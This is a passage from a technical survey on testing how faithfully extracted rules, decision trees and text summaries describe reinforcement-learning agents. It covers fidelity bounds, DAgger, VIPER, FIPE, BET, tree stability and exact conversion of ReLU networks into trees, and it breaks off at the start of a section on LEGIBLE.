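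A rule that matches the agent in all 20 states tested could still be wrong in up to about 14% of the states it covers, at the 95% upper confidence limit. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 matches without an error.

Even a large test set leaves few decisions per leaf if the tree is also large. The drone trees of Farooq and Iqbal have about 1,800 leaves at depth 15, so their 20,000 test decisions average 11 per leaf. A leaf that matches the agent in all 11 could still have an error rate of 24%. At depth 20 there are about 4,200 leaves, with fewer than five test decisions each on average, and even a leaf that matches in five out of five could have an error rate of 45%. Their results also suggest that small leaves are less reliable. The average precision of a leaf on held-out states was 94%, below the 97.9% fidelity of the whole tree. If that average counts all leaves equally, the leaves with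 few states must be lowering it.

Two further problems make the limits too optimistic. The first is that successive states in an episode are nearly identical, so the 20 pedestrian states may come from only two encounters, in which case $n = 2$ and the limit is 78%. The second is that a rule may be tested on the same states used to select it. Suppose an algorithm tries 100 candidate rules that are each wrong 14% of the time. About five of them will match the agent in all 20 states by luck, and the algorithm will keep those. A fair test therefore needs states that were not used to choose the rule.

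In a simulator, one can easily place 300 different pedestrians in front of the agent and record what it does. This gives a much better estimate of the rule's precision, provided the staged encounters resemble real ones. The rule's coverage still has to be measured in ordinary driving, where pedestrians appear at their normal rate.

### Turning descriptions in words into rules

A description in words can go through the same tests once somebody has converted it into rules. Terra and colleagues do this in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. They explain ready-made networks for cart-pole, Mountain Car and the lunar lander, and an agent that tilts mobile-phone antennas in a simulator, with a log of about 10,000 steps for each. Their method works as follows:

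1. For each feature, a small decision tree that sees only this feature picks thresholds and divides its values into categories such as "low", "medium" and "high".
2. For each action, a clustering algorithm groups the states in which the agent took that action.
3. In each cluster, the method keeps the most common combinations of categories until they account for 70% of the states. A feature enters the cluster's condition only if it has the same category in all of these combinations.
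4. A template puts the conditions into words, for example that the antenna tilts up when interference is below medium and throughput is low.

A language model only translates the user's question into a database query. Terra and colleagues also let three language models write the descriptions, but the models left out some of the information.

The same condition can appear under two actions, so the conversion into rules has to resolve conflicts. Terra and colleagues tried four ways of weighting the conditions. The best one used the rule's precision, which is the share of states meeting the condition in which the agent takes the action. A state that meets no condition gets the action of the nearest condition.

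The *length* of an explanation is its number of conditions, and *duplicates* are conditions that appear under more than one action. *Uncovered* states are those that meet no condition. The evaluation also includes fidelity on the log and an F1 score. The table shows averages over the four tasks for two to seven categories per feature.

| Categories | Length | Duplicates | Uncovered | Fidelity | F1 |
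|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.8 | 2.9 | 2.1% | 74.7% | 59.1 |
| 3 | 15.7 | 1.3 | 4.0% | 78.5% | 70.4 |
| 4 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 5.6% | 76.8% | 69.9 |
| 5 | 20.3 | 0.8 | 5.0% | 80.2% | 75.1 |
| 6 | 21.3 | 0.6 | 5.5% | 79.8% | 75.1 |
| 7 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 6.7% | 79.4% | 74.3 |

Fidelity was highest with five and six categories per feature. Terra and colleagues attribute the drop at seven to the shorter explanations, which leave more states uncovered. This probably happens because more categories allow many more combinations. The lunar lander has eight features, which allow 256 combinations with two categories each and almost 5.8 million with seven. The conditions become narrower, but there are still around 20 of them, so more states match none and the predicted action for those states is a guess.

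Overfitting cannot explain the drop, because Terra and colleagues tested the rules on the same log that produced them. The proof about deeper levels does not rule out the drop, because they form new clusters for each number of categories and discard rare combinations. If they had kept the old thresholds when adding new ones and labelled every combination with its most common action, fidelity on this log could not have fallen. The drop from six to seven categories is only 0.4 points, compared with a dip of 1.7 points at four, so the exact position of the peak means little.

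The F1 scores improved much more than fidelity. On Mountain Car, two categories gave a fidelity of 87.9% but an average recall of only 62.7%. Recall is the share of the states with a given action in which the rules also give that action, apparently averaged here over the three actions. Rules that almost never gave one of the actions could produce these figures. Five categories raised recall to 91.6% but increased fidelity by less than four points. Recall is a useful check when one action dominates. For example, the driving rule "always: keep speed" has a fidelity of 76.5% but an average recall of only 50%, because it never brakes. Recall would not reveal the missing pedestrians, though, because the gap level covers 91.5% of all braking states but none of those involving pedestrians.

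Terra and colleagues also varied the 70% threshold. Including every combination covered every state but lowered fidelity from 67.4% to 63.1%, and they conclude that the rare combinations are mostly outliers. The drop could also come from their all-or-nothing rule for features, because a single unusual state in a cluster can remove a feature from the condition and make it too vague. The rare states, which would include the pedestrians in the driving log, may be good evidence that this method cannot use.

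Adjusting the thresholds afterwards brought small gains but had a drawback. On Mountain Car, tuning for F1 raised it from 87.0 to 88.9 but also increased the number of duplicates from 1.9 to 3.5, so readers would more often find the same condition under two different actions.

### Metrics for logical rules

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes four metrics for rules in formal logic. *Inductive logic programming* searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples, given some background facts. The researchers' program looks for the shortest such rules. They applied it to a car at a junction, two warehouse robots that deliver shelves, and a game in which two defenders keep an adversary away from a target. In one warehouse rule, a robot that carries nothing moves forward if a shelf due for delivery is at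 most one cell to the north.

The first metric, the *activation rate*, takes all the states in which the agent chose an action and gives the share in which the rules for that action apply:

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{states where the agent takes } a \text{ and the rules give } a}{\text{states where the agent takes } a}.$$

Veronese and colleagues describe the activation rate as a measure of how relevant and precise the rules are, but its formula is recall. The driving rule "brake if the gap is short" has an activation rate of 91.5% and a precision of 71.7%. The rule "always brake" would have an activation rate of 100%, so a high rate indicates a good rule only when considered together with precision.

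Tracking the rate for each action still showed useful differences. In the warehouse, the rate for loading a shelf rose clearly during training, while the rates for moving and turning stayed nearly constant. Veronese and colleagues suggest this is because loading has one clear purpose, whereas a robot can replace a right turn with three left turns. When they tested the finished rules in larger warehouses, the rates generally fell, but the rate for loading remained high. The rate for all the rules together rose from about 8% to almost 30% during training. The paper defines this total as a sum over actions or rules, which can exceed 100%, so the 30% is hard to interpret.

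*Feature coverage* is the share of all conditions in the rules that mention a given feature. It differs from coverage in the usual sense because it counts conditions instead of states. The four bottom rules of the driving tree contain eight conditions, two about pedestrians and two about whether the gap is closing. Both features therefore score 25%, although one separates states with a long gap, the other separates states with a short gap, and they correct very different numbers of errors.

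The other two metrics compare two sets of rules. *Syntactic distance* is the share of conditions that the two sets do not have in common, counting each whole rule body as one condition. *Semantic distance* compares the actions that the two sets give in the same states. "Brake if the gap is under 20 metres" and "brake if the gap is under 21 metres" are as far apart as possible syntactically but almost identical semantically. Similarly, the syntactic distance for the two warehouse robots' rules did not fall much during training, while the semantic distance decreased for most actions.

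Veronese and colleagues use the distances to compare agents and stages of training, but semantic distance would also work for comparing the levels of a rule tree. When every level gives exactly one action per state, semantic distance is the share of states in which two levels give different actions. The gap level and the bottom level of the driving tree differ in 100 of 1,000 states, so their distance is 10%. Fidelity rises by only nine points from the first to the second, because 95 of the changes correct an error and five introduce one.

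### Summaries that nobody can run

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes policies in free prose. Its method, SySLLM, converts an agent's episodes into text and has a language model summarise them. According to one summary, the agent turns towards the nearest key or door. A reader learns a lot about the agent's strategy from this, but the summary does not give an action for every state, so its fidelity cannot be measured in the sense used for rules.

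Admoni and colleagues instead compared SySLLM's summaries with those written by six experts, graduate students who watched two-minute videos of agents in small grid worlds and a survival game. Annotators split all the summaries into single claims and scored each pair of claims 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. On average, SySLLM covered 84.0% of the experts' claims, and the experts' judgments supported 83.9% of SySLLM's claims. Coverage was below 80% for three agents, including one at 68.7%, although the paper describes both scores as consistently above 80%.

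These figures measure agreement with experts who watched the agent for two minutes. The experts can miss rare behaviour, and they can share a wrong impression with the language model. A study with 192 participants also suggests that a description can be convincing without being informative. Three quarters of them preferred the SySLLM summary to a video of highlights, but they were not significantly better with either one at picking out the described agent from three short clips.

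*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) first fits a decision tree to the agent and then bases the prose on the tree. Anyone can measure the tree's fidelity, though the language model may still misreport what is in it. Some claims in free prose are also easy to check directly. Admoni and colleagues report the claim about the nearest key or door alongside the agent's 93% success rate, which many other strategies could also achieve. Counting how often the agent turns towards the nearest one would be a better test. Similarly, the claim in another summary that an agent opens the red door before the blue one could be checked by measuring the share of logged episodes in which it does so.

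## Running the rules in place of the agent

Fidelity measured on logged states shows how well the rules predict the agent while the agent is in control. When the rules are in control, their actions also affect which states come next. Suppose the invented driving agent brakes behind a car that is pulling away, as it does in five logged states, and the rules keep the speed instead. The gap may shrink to four metres, which is smaller than the agent ever lets it get. The log has no states like this, so the rules were not fitted to match the agent there, and more disagreements are likely to follow.

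### The chance of an episode without disagreement

The finest level of the driving rules matches the agent in 98.5% of logged states. If the chance of a disagreement is 1.5% at every step, regardless of what happened at earlier steps, the chance of getting through a 100-step episode without one is

$$0.985^{100} \approx 0.22.$$

For the gap level, where fidelity is 89.5%, the chance is about one in 66,000. Fidelity on the log is the right figure to use here because the rules follow the agent's path until the first disagreement.

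The assumption that steps are independent is doubtful, since neighbouring states are so similar. If the 15 disagreements in the log come in three runs of five states each, a new run starts at only 0.3% of steps, and the chance of an episode without disagreements rises to about 74%. Farooq and Iqbal's drones make about 100 decisions per episode, so if steps were independent, their trees, with 97.9% fidelity, would match a drone's every decision in only 12% of episodes.

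### How much the disagreements can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of imitating an agent from its log can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, an episode has $T$ steps, and the surrogate disagrees with the agent in a share $\epsilon$ of the agent's own states. If $J$ is the expected total cost of an episode, then

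$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the rules and the agent disagree at step $t$ on the agent's own path. The chance that they first disagree at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case, the rules' cost is 1 higher than the agent's at every step from then on, which adds at most $T$. The $\epsilon_t$ add up to $T\epsilon$, so summing $\epsilon_t T$ over all steps gives $T^2\epsilon$.

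For the driving rules, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.015 = 150$, which is useless because the total cost of a 100-step episode can't exceed 100. The bound grows with the square of the episode length, so at an error rate of 0.01% it is 1 for 100 steps and 100 for 1,000 steps.

Some tasks do behave this badly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites the example of a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. Suppose the program is wrong 1.5% of the time when it sees the correct previous item. When it has to rely on its own predictions, the paper's formula gives about 35 mistakes in 100 items instead of 1.5.

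Most driving errors are easier to recover from. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound for this case. Let $u$ be the most that a single different action can cost if the agent takes over again straight afterwards, and let $\epsilon'$ be the share of disagreements in the states that the *surrogate* reaches. Then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi) + uT\epsilon'.$$

This follows from replacing the agent one step at a time. If the surrogate controls the first $t$ steps and the agent controls the rest, letting the surrogate control one more step changes an action only if the two disagree, and that change lowers performance by at most $u$. Repeating this for all $T$ steps replaces the agent completely and lowers performance by at most $uT\epsilon'$ in total.

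If the driving agent can recover from any wrong action with a loss of 3, and disagreements remain at 1.5%, the bound is 4.5. If a wrong action can make the car hit a pedestrian and forfeit the rest of the episode, $u$ is close to 100 and the bound is no better than before. The bound also requires a low error rate in the states the surrogate itself visits, which can't be measured from the agent's log.

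### DAgger: labelling the states the surrogate reaches

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), collects the missing states:

1. Run the agent, log its states and actions, and fit a surrogate.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up the action the agent would take in each of these states, and add the pairs to the data.
4. Fit a new surrogate to all the data so far, and repeat from step 2.
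5. After the last round, keep the surrogate that does best in a validation test.

In the driving example, the second round would add the four-metre gap and the agent's action there. The agent can choose some of the actions in the early rounds, because the first surrogates may reach states that later ones never do.

For suitable models, Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the surrogates has a low error rate in its own states, if some surrogate of the same type can fit the collected data well. The extra cost then grows in proportion to $uT$. The proof does not cover decision trees because it requires a smooth, convex error function, which trees do not have. Bastani and colleagues therefore describe their use of the same loop with trees as a heuristic.

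DAgger is still used for explanations. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* bases its prose descriptions on a tree fitted with DAgger. ORCAID has a similar correction step, which adds states where the rules and the network differ widely.

Adding states that only the surrogate reaches can make a small tree a worse explanation of the agent. The tree may use some of its leaves on those states and then match the agent less well in the states the agent encounters. Fidelity is therefore worth reporting on both the agent's states and the surrogate's.

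### VIPER: giving more weight to the states that matter

DAgger treats every disagreement alike. VIPER, the 2018 method by Bastani and colleagues, also takes into account how much is at stake in each state. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for $M$ episodes. This is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Label every state with the network's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
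3. Draw a new sample from all the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to
$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$
where $V(s)$ is the return the network expects from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ the return it expects if it first takes action $a$.
4. Fit a tree to the sample with CART.

After $N$ rounds, VIPER selects the tree that does best in validation, which is not necessarily the last one. If validation measures return, VIPER picks the tree that plays best, though another tree may agree with the network more often.

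Suppose the driving network estimates a return of 60 if the car brakes for a pedestrian and −40 if it keeps its speed, so the weight of that state is 100. On an empty road, where the estimates are 60 and 58, the weight is 2, so VIPER draws the pedestrian state 50 times as often. For networks that estimate only action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of $Q$. The weight then depends on how unlikely the network is to choose an action, which may not match how much harm the action would do.

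The weights come from an exact relationship. If $G$ is the expected return, then

$$G(\pi) - G(\hat{\pi}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\left[V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t, \hat{\pi}(s_t))\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state that the *surrogate* reaches at step $t$. The value-regret sum in the previous section has the same terms but averages them over the agent's states, so it can miss losses that happen only after the rules have left the agent's path.

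#### Results from 2018 and later findings

Bastani and colleagues' main test was Atari Pong, with seven numbers describing the ball and paddle instead of an image. After 80 rounds of ten episodes, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes and a perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. On cart-pole, a tree with three nodes got a perfect score. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes to earn a return of 4,014, against the network's 4,189. Bastani and colleagues report the trees' returns but not their fidelity to the agent.

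Bastani and colleagues also trained a network on a simplified Pong in which the player keeps a ball in the air. The network earned a perfect average score over 50 episodes, and VIPER's 31-node tree also had a perfect average. But a program that checked every starting position found one where the tree could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The network did not fail from that position. Fifty perfect games are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, by the same calculation as for rules without errors. The researchers fixed the tree by adding a test at the top that gives a safer action in that region, which is in effect an exception.

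*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but don't achieve the best possible performance for their size. Kohler and colleagues consider VIPER's trees too large to be interpretable. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together.

### High fidelity with a low return, and the reverse

Bastani and colleagues use an example to show how far fidelity and return can diverge. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with 33 cells on each side. A side exit near the left end is worth 102 points, and the right end is worth slightly less, say 101.5. The agent walks left and takes the side exit.

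A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the agent in 33 of the 34 states it reaches (97%), but its one error makes it walk past the exit and earn nothing. A surrogate that always goes right is a good policy, earning 101.5 points, but it describes the agent poorly, agreeing with it in one of 34 states (3%).

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) fitted simple surrogates to agents that play Atari games. On Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression matched the agent in 82.9% of states but earned a low return. On Road Runner, a decision tree matched the agent in only 54.7% of states but earned more than the agent did. The surrogates were fitted to very few states, 36 for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner, chosen because they lie between the regions of two actions. The paper does not report how often the agent takes its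 most common action, so the 82.9% may be less impressive than it seems. The later *ReShap* method by Qian and colleagues uses all the logged states instead.

A closer match can even come with a lower return. Four Cubist rules matched the agent more closely than one rule did, but controlled the inverted pendulum less well. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues judge a surrogate partly by the ratio of its return to the network's, which should be close to 1. When both returns are negative, a ratio above 1 means the surrogate did worse. On Mountain Car, Bekkemoen and Langseth's groups averaged −133 and the agent −114, a ratio of 1.17.

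Policies with equal returns can also behave differently. The pendulum network of Al-Tamari and Kadour held the pole almost vertical, while their equally successful tree kept it swinging between two limits. The reward doesn't distinguish between these behaviours, so only comparing the visited states reveals the difference.

### FIPE: rewarding agreement directly

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods like VIPER favour high returns over faithful explanations. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return:

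$$R = U - \eta\left(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat{\pi}(a \mid s)\right)^2,$$

where $U$ is the discounted return, the bracket compares the probabilities that the agent and the surrogate give to an action, and $\eta$ sets how much agreement counts.

FIPE runs a mixture of the agent and the surrogate, fits a new surrogate to the enlarged data, and keeps it if its penalised return is higher than the old one's. It also stores up to ten surrogates and ranks them through repeated small tests, so that the ranking doesn't depend on one lucky test.

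Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on battles in StarCraft II, a strategy game. The agent controls three marines in the 3m task and eight in the 8m task. They trained each surrogate ten times from scratch and ran it for 20 episodes each time. The table shows how often each surrogate agreed with the agent and how often it won.

| Surrogate | 3m: agreement | 3m: wins | 8m: agreement | 8m: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
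| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

On 3m, FIPE improved both measures considerably. On 8m, all five surrogates agreed with the agent 76% to 80% of the time, but their win rates ranged from almost 0 to 79%. The VIPER tree and the support vector machine differed by 0.4 points in agreement and by 78 points in win rate. The most faithful surrogate, FIPE's tree, won less than a quarter of its games. The two that won most often are much harder to read than a short list of rules.

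These results don't show how much the penalty contributes, because FIPE differs from DAgger and VIPER in other ways, such as the ranking of stored surrogates. It is also unclear whether Liu and colleagues measured agreement in the agent's states or the surrogate's, though their formula suggests the agent's.

### BET: finding where a surrogate is likely to be wrong

*BET* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), by a team that includes all three FIPE authors, estimates where errors will occur. It assumes that mistakes are less likely in regions where the agent always takes the same action. BET groups the logged states by action, clusters each group, and stores the cluster centres, which it calls "Bones". It assigns a new state to the action whose Bones are closest on average. It then repeats the process among the states assigned to the same branch.

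The resulting explanation is layered, with a rough division by action at the top and finer divisions below. A branch for "keep speed" can contain a smaller branch for "brake", which works like an exception. But the conditions are distances to example states, so readers don't get thresholds such as "gap under 20 metres".

The table compares BET with other surrogates over 200 episodes per task. BOCMER is an earlier method that keeps a standard type of model and selects the data for it. The last task pits two weak units against one strong enemy.

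| Policy | Lunar Lander, return | Flappy Bird, return | 3m, wins | Two against one, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 283 | 24.8 | 94.2% | 95.3% |
| CART | −310 | −4.9 | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| DAgger | 26 | 18.1 | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| VIPER | −71 | 14.3 | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| BOCMER | 269 | 24.8 | 81.5% | 83.2% |
| BET | 283 | 24.5 | 88.2% | 94.0% |

BET came close to the agent on every task. The paper also reports that BET had the highest fidelity throughout, measured over 100 tests of 1,000 decisions each, but shows the values only in a chart. The older methods may be able to score higher than they did here. For example, Ringer and Tokic got a return of 233 on another version of Lunar Lander from an ordinary tree fitted to logged states.

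States far from all Bones count as error-prone. In a test with artificial data, these states lay mostly near the boundaries between classes. In the two-against-one battle, BET flagged the choice between attacking and retreating to avoid damage, which makes sense because the right choice depends on small differences in health. Distance from the Bones could also serve as a warning that the rules are being applied to unfamiliar states. But the paper doesn't report how often surrogates made errors in the flagged states. The risk of an error also doesn't indicate how serious it would be. The driving agent's pedestrian states, where a mistake would be worst, might form a tight cluster that BET classifies as safe.

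### Running each level separately

For a layered explanation, a test has to cover every level, because a reader may stop at any of them. The following procedure combines the measures above:

1. Give each level exactly one action in every state. Extracted rules may leave some states uncovered, as in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, and need a fallback there. Count how often each level uses it.
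2. Run the agent and each level from the same starting states, with the same random events where the simulator allows it.
3. Compare the returns, including their spread.
4. Measure fidelity in the agent's states and in the level's own states.
5. Compare how much time each policy spends in each region of the finest level. If the shares are $p_i$ for the agent and $q_i$ for the rules, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$ is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no region in common.
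6. List the failures by type, and check whether the agent fails in the same situations.
7. For each measure, note the depth at which the rules match the agent.

Suppose the driving agent earns 1 point per step for 100 steps, and a collision ends the episode. The agent never crashes, so its return is 100. If one episode in five contains a pedestrian, on average halfway through, the gap level earns about 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. This is close to the agent's return, even though the car hits someone in every fifth episode. The gap level also brakes behind cars that are pulling away, so it falls further back. If it spends 78%, 2%, 16% and 4% of its time in the four bottom regions, compared with the agent's 68%, 2%, 22% and 8%, the difference in step 5 is 10%.

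The collisions stop only at the bottom level of the decision tree, but one level earlier in the version with exceptions, because its pedestrian rule sits directly under the default. The depth needed to match the agent's behaviour therefore depends on how the tree arranges its rules as well as on the agent.

To find which branch makes a level fail, one can let the rules choose actions only in the states that one branch covers and let the agent act everywhere else. To measure how well the agent recovers from a mistake, one can let the rules take a single wrong action and then give control back to the agent. The resulting loss in return is an estimate of $u$ for that situation.

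Published tests cover only parts of this procedure. Coppens and colleagues ran two levels of their Mario rules but did not report fidelity. Ringer and Tokic ran trees cut at successive depths but reported only returns, not fidelity.

Ringer and Tokic's own pruning method counts how often the running tree visits each node, removes the least-visited nodes in batches, and runs the tree again. If the return drops too far, it splits the batch in half and tries again, which isolates the nodes that the return depends on. The method would protect a rare but important rule, such as the one for pedestrians, if the reward penalises collisions heavily enough. But it accepts any change that keeps the return high, even if the tree then behaves differently from the agent.

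Such tests need many episodes. The lunar-lander tree with 32 leaves scored 206 ± 91, and the one with 116 leaves scored 138 ± 164. If the ± values are standard deviations between episodes, the 68-point difference would have a standard error of about 42 with 20 episodes per tree and 13 with 200. With 20 episodes, the smaller tree's lead could easily be due to chance.

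## Whether the rules reflect how the agent decides

Fidelity and return only compare behaviour, so rules that score well on both may still rely on features that the network ignores.

### Two trees with the same fidelity

The driving network in the earlier example may respond to the brake lights of the car ahead. Suppose the log records the lights, and they are on in all 220 states where a short gap is closing and off in all 80 where the lead car is pulling away. "Short gap and closing: brake" and "short gap and brake lights on: brake" then cover the same states. Both tests lower the impurity by the same amount, so CART's choice between them is arbitrary. The two resulting trees give the same action in every logged state, and each has a fidelity of 98.5%.

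The two trees disagree when the gap to a car with broken brake lights is closing. If the network responds to the lights, it will probably treat this case like the 80 logged states without lights and keep its speed about 94% of the time. The tree that tests the lights would then be right about 94% of the time, and the tree that tests the gap about 6%. If the network responds to the gap instead, it will brake about 95% of the time, and the tree that tests the gap will be the accurate one.

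More logging won't separate the effects of the two features while they always change together. A better test is to take the 220 logged states with a closing gap, switch the lights off in the data, and check the network's action in each altered state. This works here because the agent could encounter such states, since a car can slow down with broken lights.

When two features differ in only a few states, the tree depends on which of those states the log contains. Suppose the lights and the gap predict different actions in 1% of short-gap states, and the agent's action fits the lights in 80% of these. A log with 300 short-gap states has about three where the predictions differ. In roughly one log in ten, the gap fits at least two of the three, and CART will probably split on the gap. If the log had 30 of these states, the gap would fit most of them in fewer than one log in a thousand.

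### How much fitted trees change between samples

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, write that a tree that approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" of the model. Their measurements make this hard to accept. They extracted ten trees from one random forest that predicts diabetes risk, drawing new samples each time, and counted how many corresponding nodes tested the same feature at the same threshold. On average, 52% of the nodes matched with 2,000 samples per node and 67% with 20,000, compared with 22% and 25% for an older method. Since the trees all came from the same forest, at most one of several different trees can mirror its computation. The measure is strict, though, because a slightly different threshold counts as a mismatch, and a different test near the top can change all the tests below it.

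Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, worked out how many samples a stable tree needs. Before each split, their algorithm estimates the chance that a new sample would favour a different split. If the chance is too high, it generates more artificial cases, labels them with the original model, and checks again. For two candidate splits whose impurity scores differ by $\Delta$, the number of cases needed is about

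$$n \approx \frac{2 z^2 \sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the comparison varies from case to case and $z$ is 1.28 for a 10% risk of a different choice. The factor of 2 appears because both the current sample and the imagined new one vary. If $\sigma$ is 0.3, a difference of 0.01 between the scores takes about 3,000 cases, and a difference of 0.001 takes about 300,000. Closely correlated features produce exactly these small differences.

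In a simulation with five features, Zhou and colleagues fitted 100 five-layer trees to the same random forest at each of three sample sizes. When the algorithm could use up to a million cases per split, all 100 trees had the same structure. Lower limits produced a variety of structures, but fidelity stayed around 95%. High fidelity therefore doesn't show that another sample would produce the same rules. On a real questionnaire about depression, with up to 500,000 cases per split, 86 of 100 trees had the same structure.

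These are results for random forests, and comparable measurements for trained agents are hard to find. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) also notes that earlier work on imitating models with trees had largely neglected stability. Stability is easy to check on an agent by logging several separate sets of episodes, fitting a tree to each, and reporting how often each test near the top recurs. Zhou and colleagues point out that trees vary most near the bottom, but a change near the top affects every rule beneath it.

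Whether instability matters depends on how people use the tree. If the tree replaces the model, its rules explain its decisions even if chance determined their structure. Zhou and colleagues argue that the structure has to be reproducible when the tree is supposed to explain the model. But reproducibility isn't enough, because an algorithm that always picks the first listed of several perfectly correlated features is perfectly stable and may still pick the wrong one.

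### Rewriting a network exactly as a tree

One way to avoid guessing is to derive the tree from the network's weights. This is possible for networks built from *ReLU* units, which are very common in reinforcement learning. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive (the unit is on) and 0 otherwise (the unit is off). Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula.

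Take a braking network with two inputs, the gap $g$ in metres and the closing speed $c$ in metres per second, and two ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 20 - g), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 3c - g).$$

Unit 1 is on when the gap is under 20 metres. Unit 2 is on when the car would close the gap within three seconds. The network brakes if its score, $h_1 + 2h_2 - 15$, is positive. The tree first tests unit 1, then unit 2, and has a formula at each of its four leaves:

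| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Brakes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $-15$ | never |
| on | off | $5 - g$ | $g < 5$ |
| off | on | $6c - 2g - 15$ | $3c - g > 7.5$ |
| on | on | $5 + 6c - 3g$ | $3g < 6c + 5$ |

Orfanos and Lelis (2023) prove in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* that, for ReLU networks with a single output, the tree gives the same score as the network for every possible input.

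The tests in the exact tree differ from the ones CART would find. If the lead car is travelling at the same speed, unit 1 switches on at 20 metres, but the action doesn't change until 5 metres. A tree fitted to the actions in those states would therefore split at 5 metres. The fitted tree would describe the behaviour more briefly, but the exact tree is a better description of the computation.

#### Why exactness costs readability

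A tree for $d$ units in one hidden layer has $2^d$ leaves and $2^d - 1$ tests, so it has $2^{d+1} - 1$ nodes. Alikhasi and Lelis (2024), in *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, treat every node as a *sub-policy*, because the part of the tree below it also turns states into actions. In the example, keeping unit 1 permanently on gives a sub-policy with the score $(20 - g) + 2h_2 - 15$, which can run in any state, even at gaps above 20 metres. A tree for two units has seven sub-policies. Testing unit 2 first would give two different ones in the middle of the tree, so the two orders together give nine. Over all orders, $d$ units give $3^d$ sub-policies, since each unit can be fixed on, fixed off or left alone.

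A layer of 256 units, which is an ordinary size, would have a full tree of about $2 \times 10^{77}$ nodes. Many combinations of on and off units are impossible, so the tree can be much smaller when there are few features. With two features, each unit divides the plane along a straight line, and 256 lines create at most 32,897 regions. With 69 features, the limit is above $10^{60}$ regions.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers*, leave out the impossible branches and add tests that compare the scores of different actions, so every leaf ends in one action. Their trees grow only polynomially with the width of the network's widest layer. They keep the network for controlling the agent and use the trees for automatic verification, where a computer can work through thousands of leaves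 that no person would read. Verification became up to 21 times faster on Mountain Car and twice as fast on cart-pole.

Besides being large, the tree is hard to interpret because each test can combine all the features in a weighted sum, and these sums need not mean anything to people. The order of the units within a layer is also arbitrary, so the top of the tree contains one unit's test rather than a general rule about the agent, and cutting the tree there wouldn't give a useful overview.

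#### Reusing parts of a network

Alikhasi and Lelis extracted sub-policies to help agents learn new tasks, not to explain the old ones. They trained networks with only six hidden units so they could examine every sub-policy. They then turned the sub-policies into *options*, actions that each run a sub-policy for a fixed number of steps, and used a search to select the options that would most help a randomly acting agent solve other training tasks.

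One set of experiments began with small single-wall mazes and moved on to a larger grid divided into four rooms. In the hardest version, where the agent and the goal were in rooms that don't adjoin, only the agent with these options learned an optimal policy. In one episode, the options reduced the agent's decisions from 39 to 10. Options made from whole networks were less effective, which suggests that the decomposition itself helped. In another grid world, each move takes a sequence of four actions, and on the smallest grid most of the extracted options closely matched these sequences. The averages come from the best 24 of 30 runs for each method, so they exclude the worst failures.

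The results show that parts of a trained network can carry out reusable pieces of behaviour. But the search selected sub-policies for their usefulness in other tasks, and an option can run in states where the original network would have activated different units. A useful option therefore may not correspond to a step in the original agent's decisions.

### Enforcing a general rule on the agent

Another approach is to intervene while the agent is running. LEGIBLE, which Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues introduced in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, does this in three steps:

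1. **Extract rules.** LEGIBLE logs 600 episodes and learns separate rules for taking and for avoiding each action. It favours features that the attribution method LIME rates as important, and keeps rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply at least 1% of the time.
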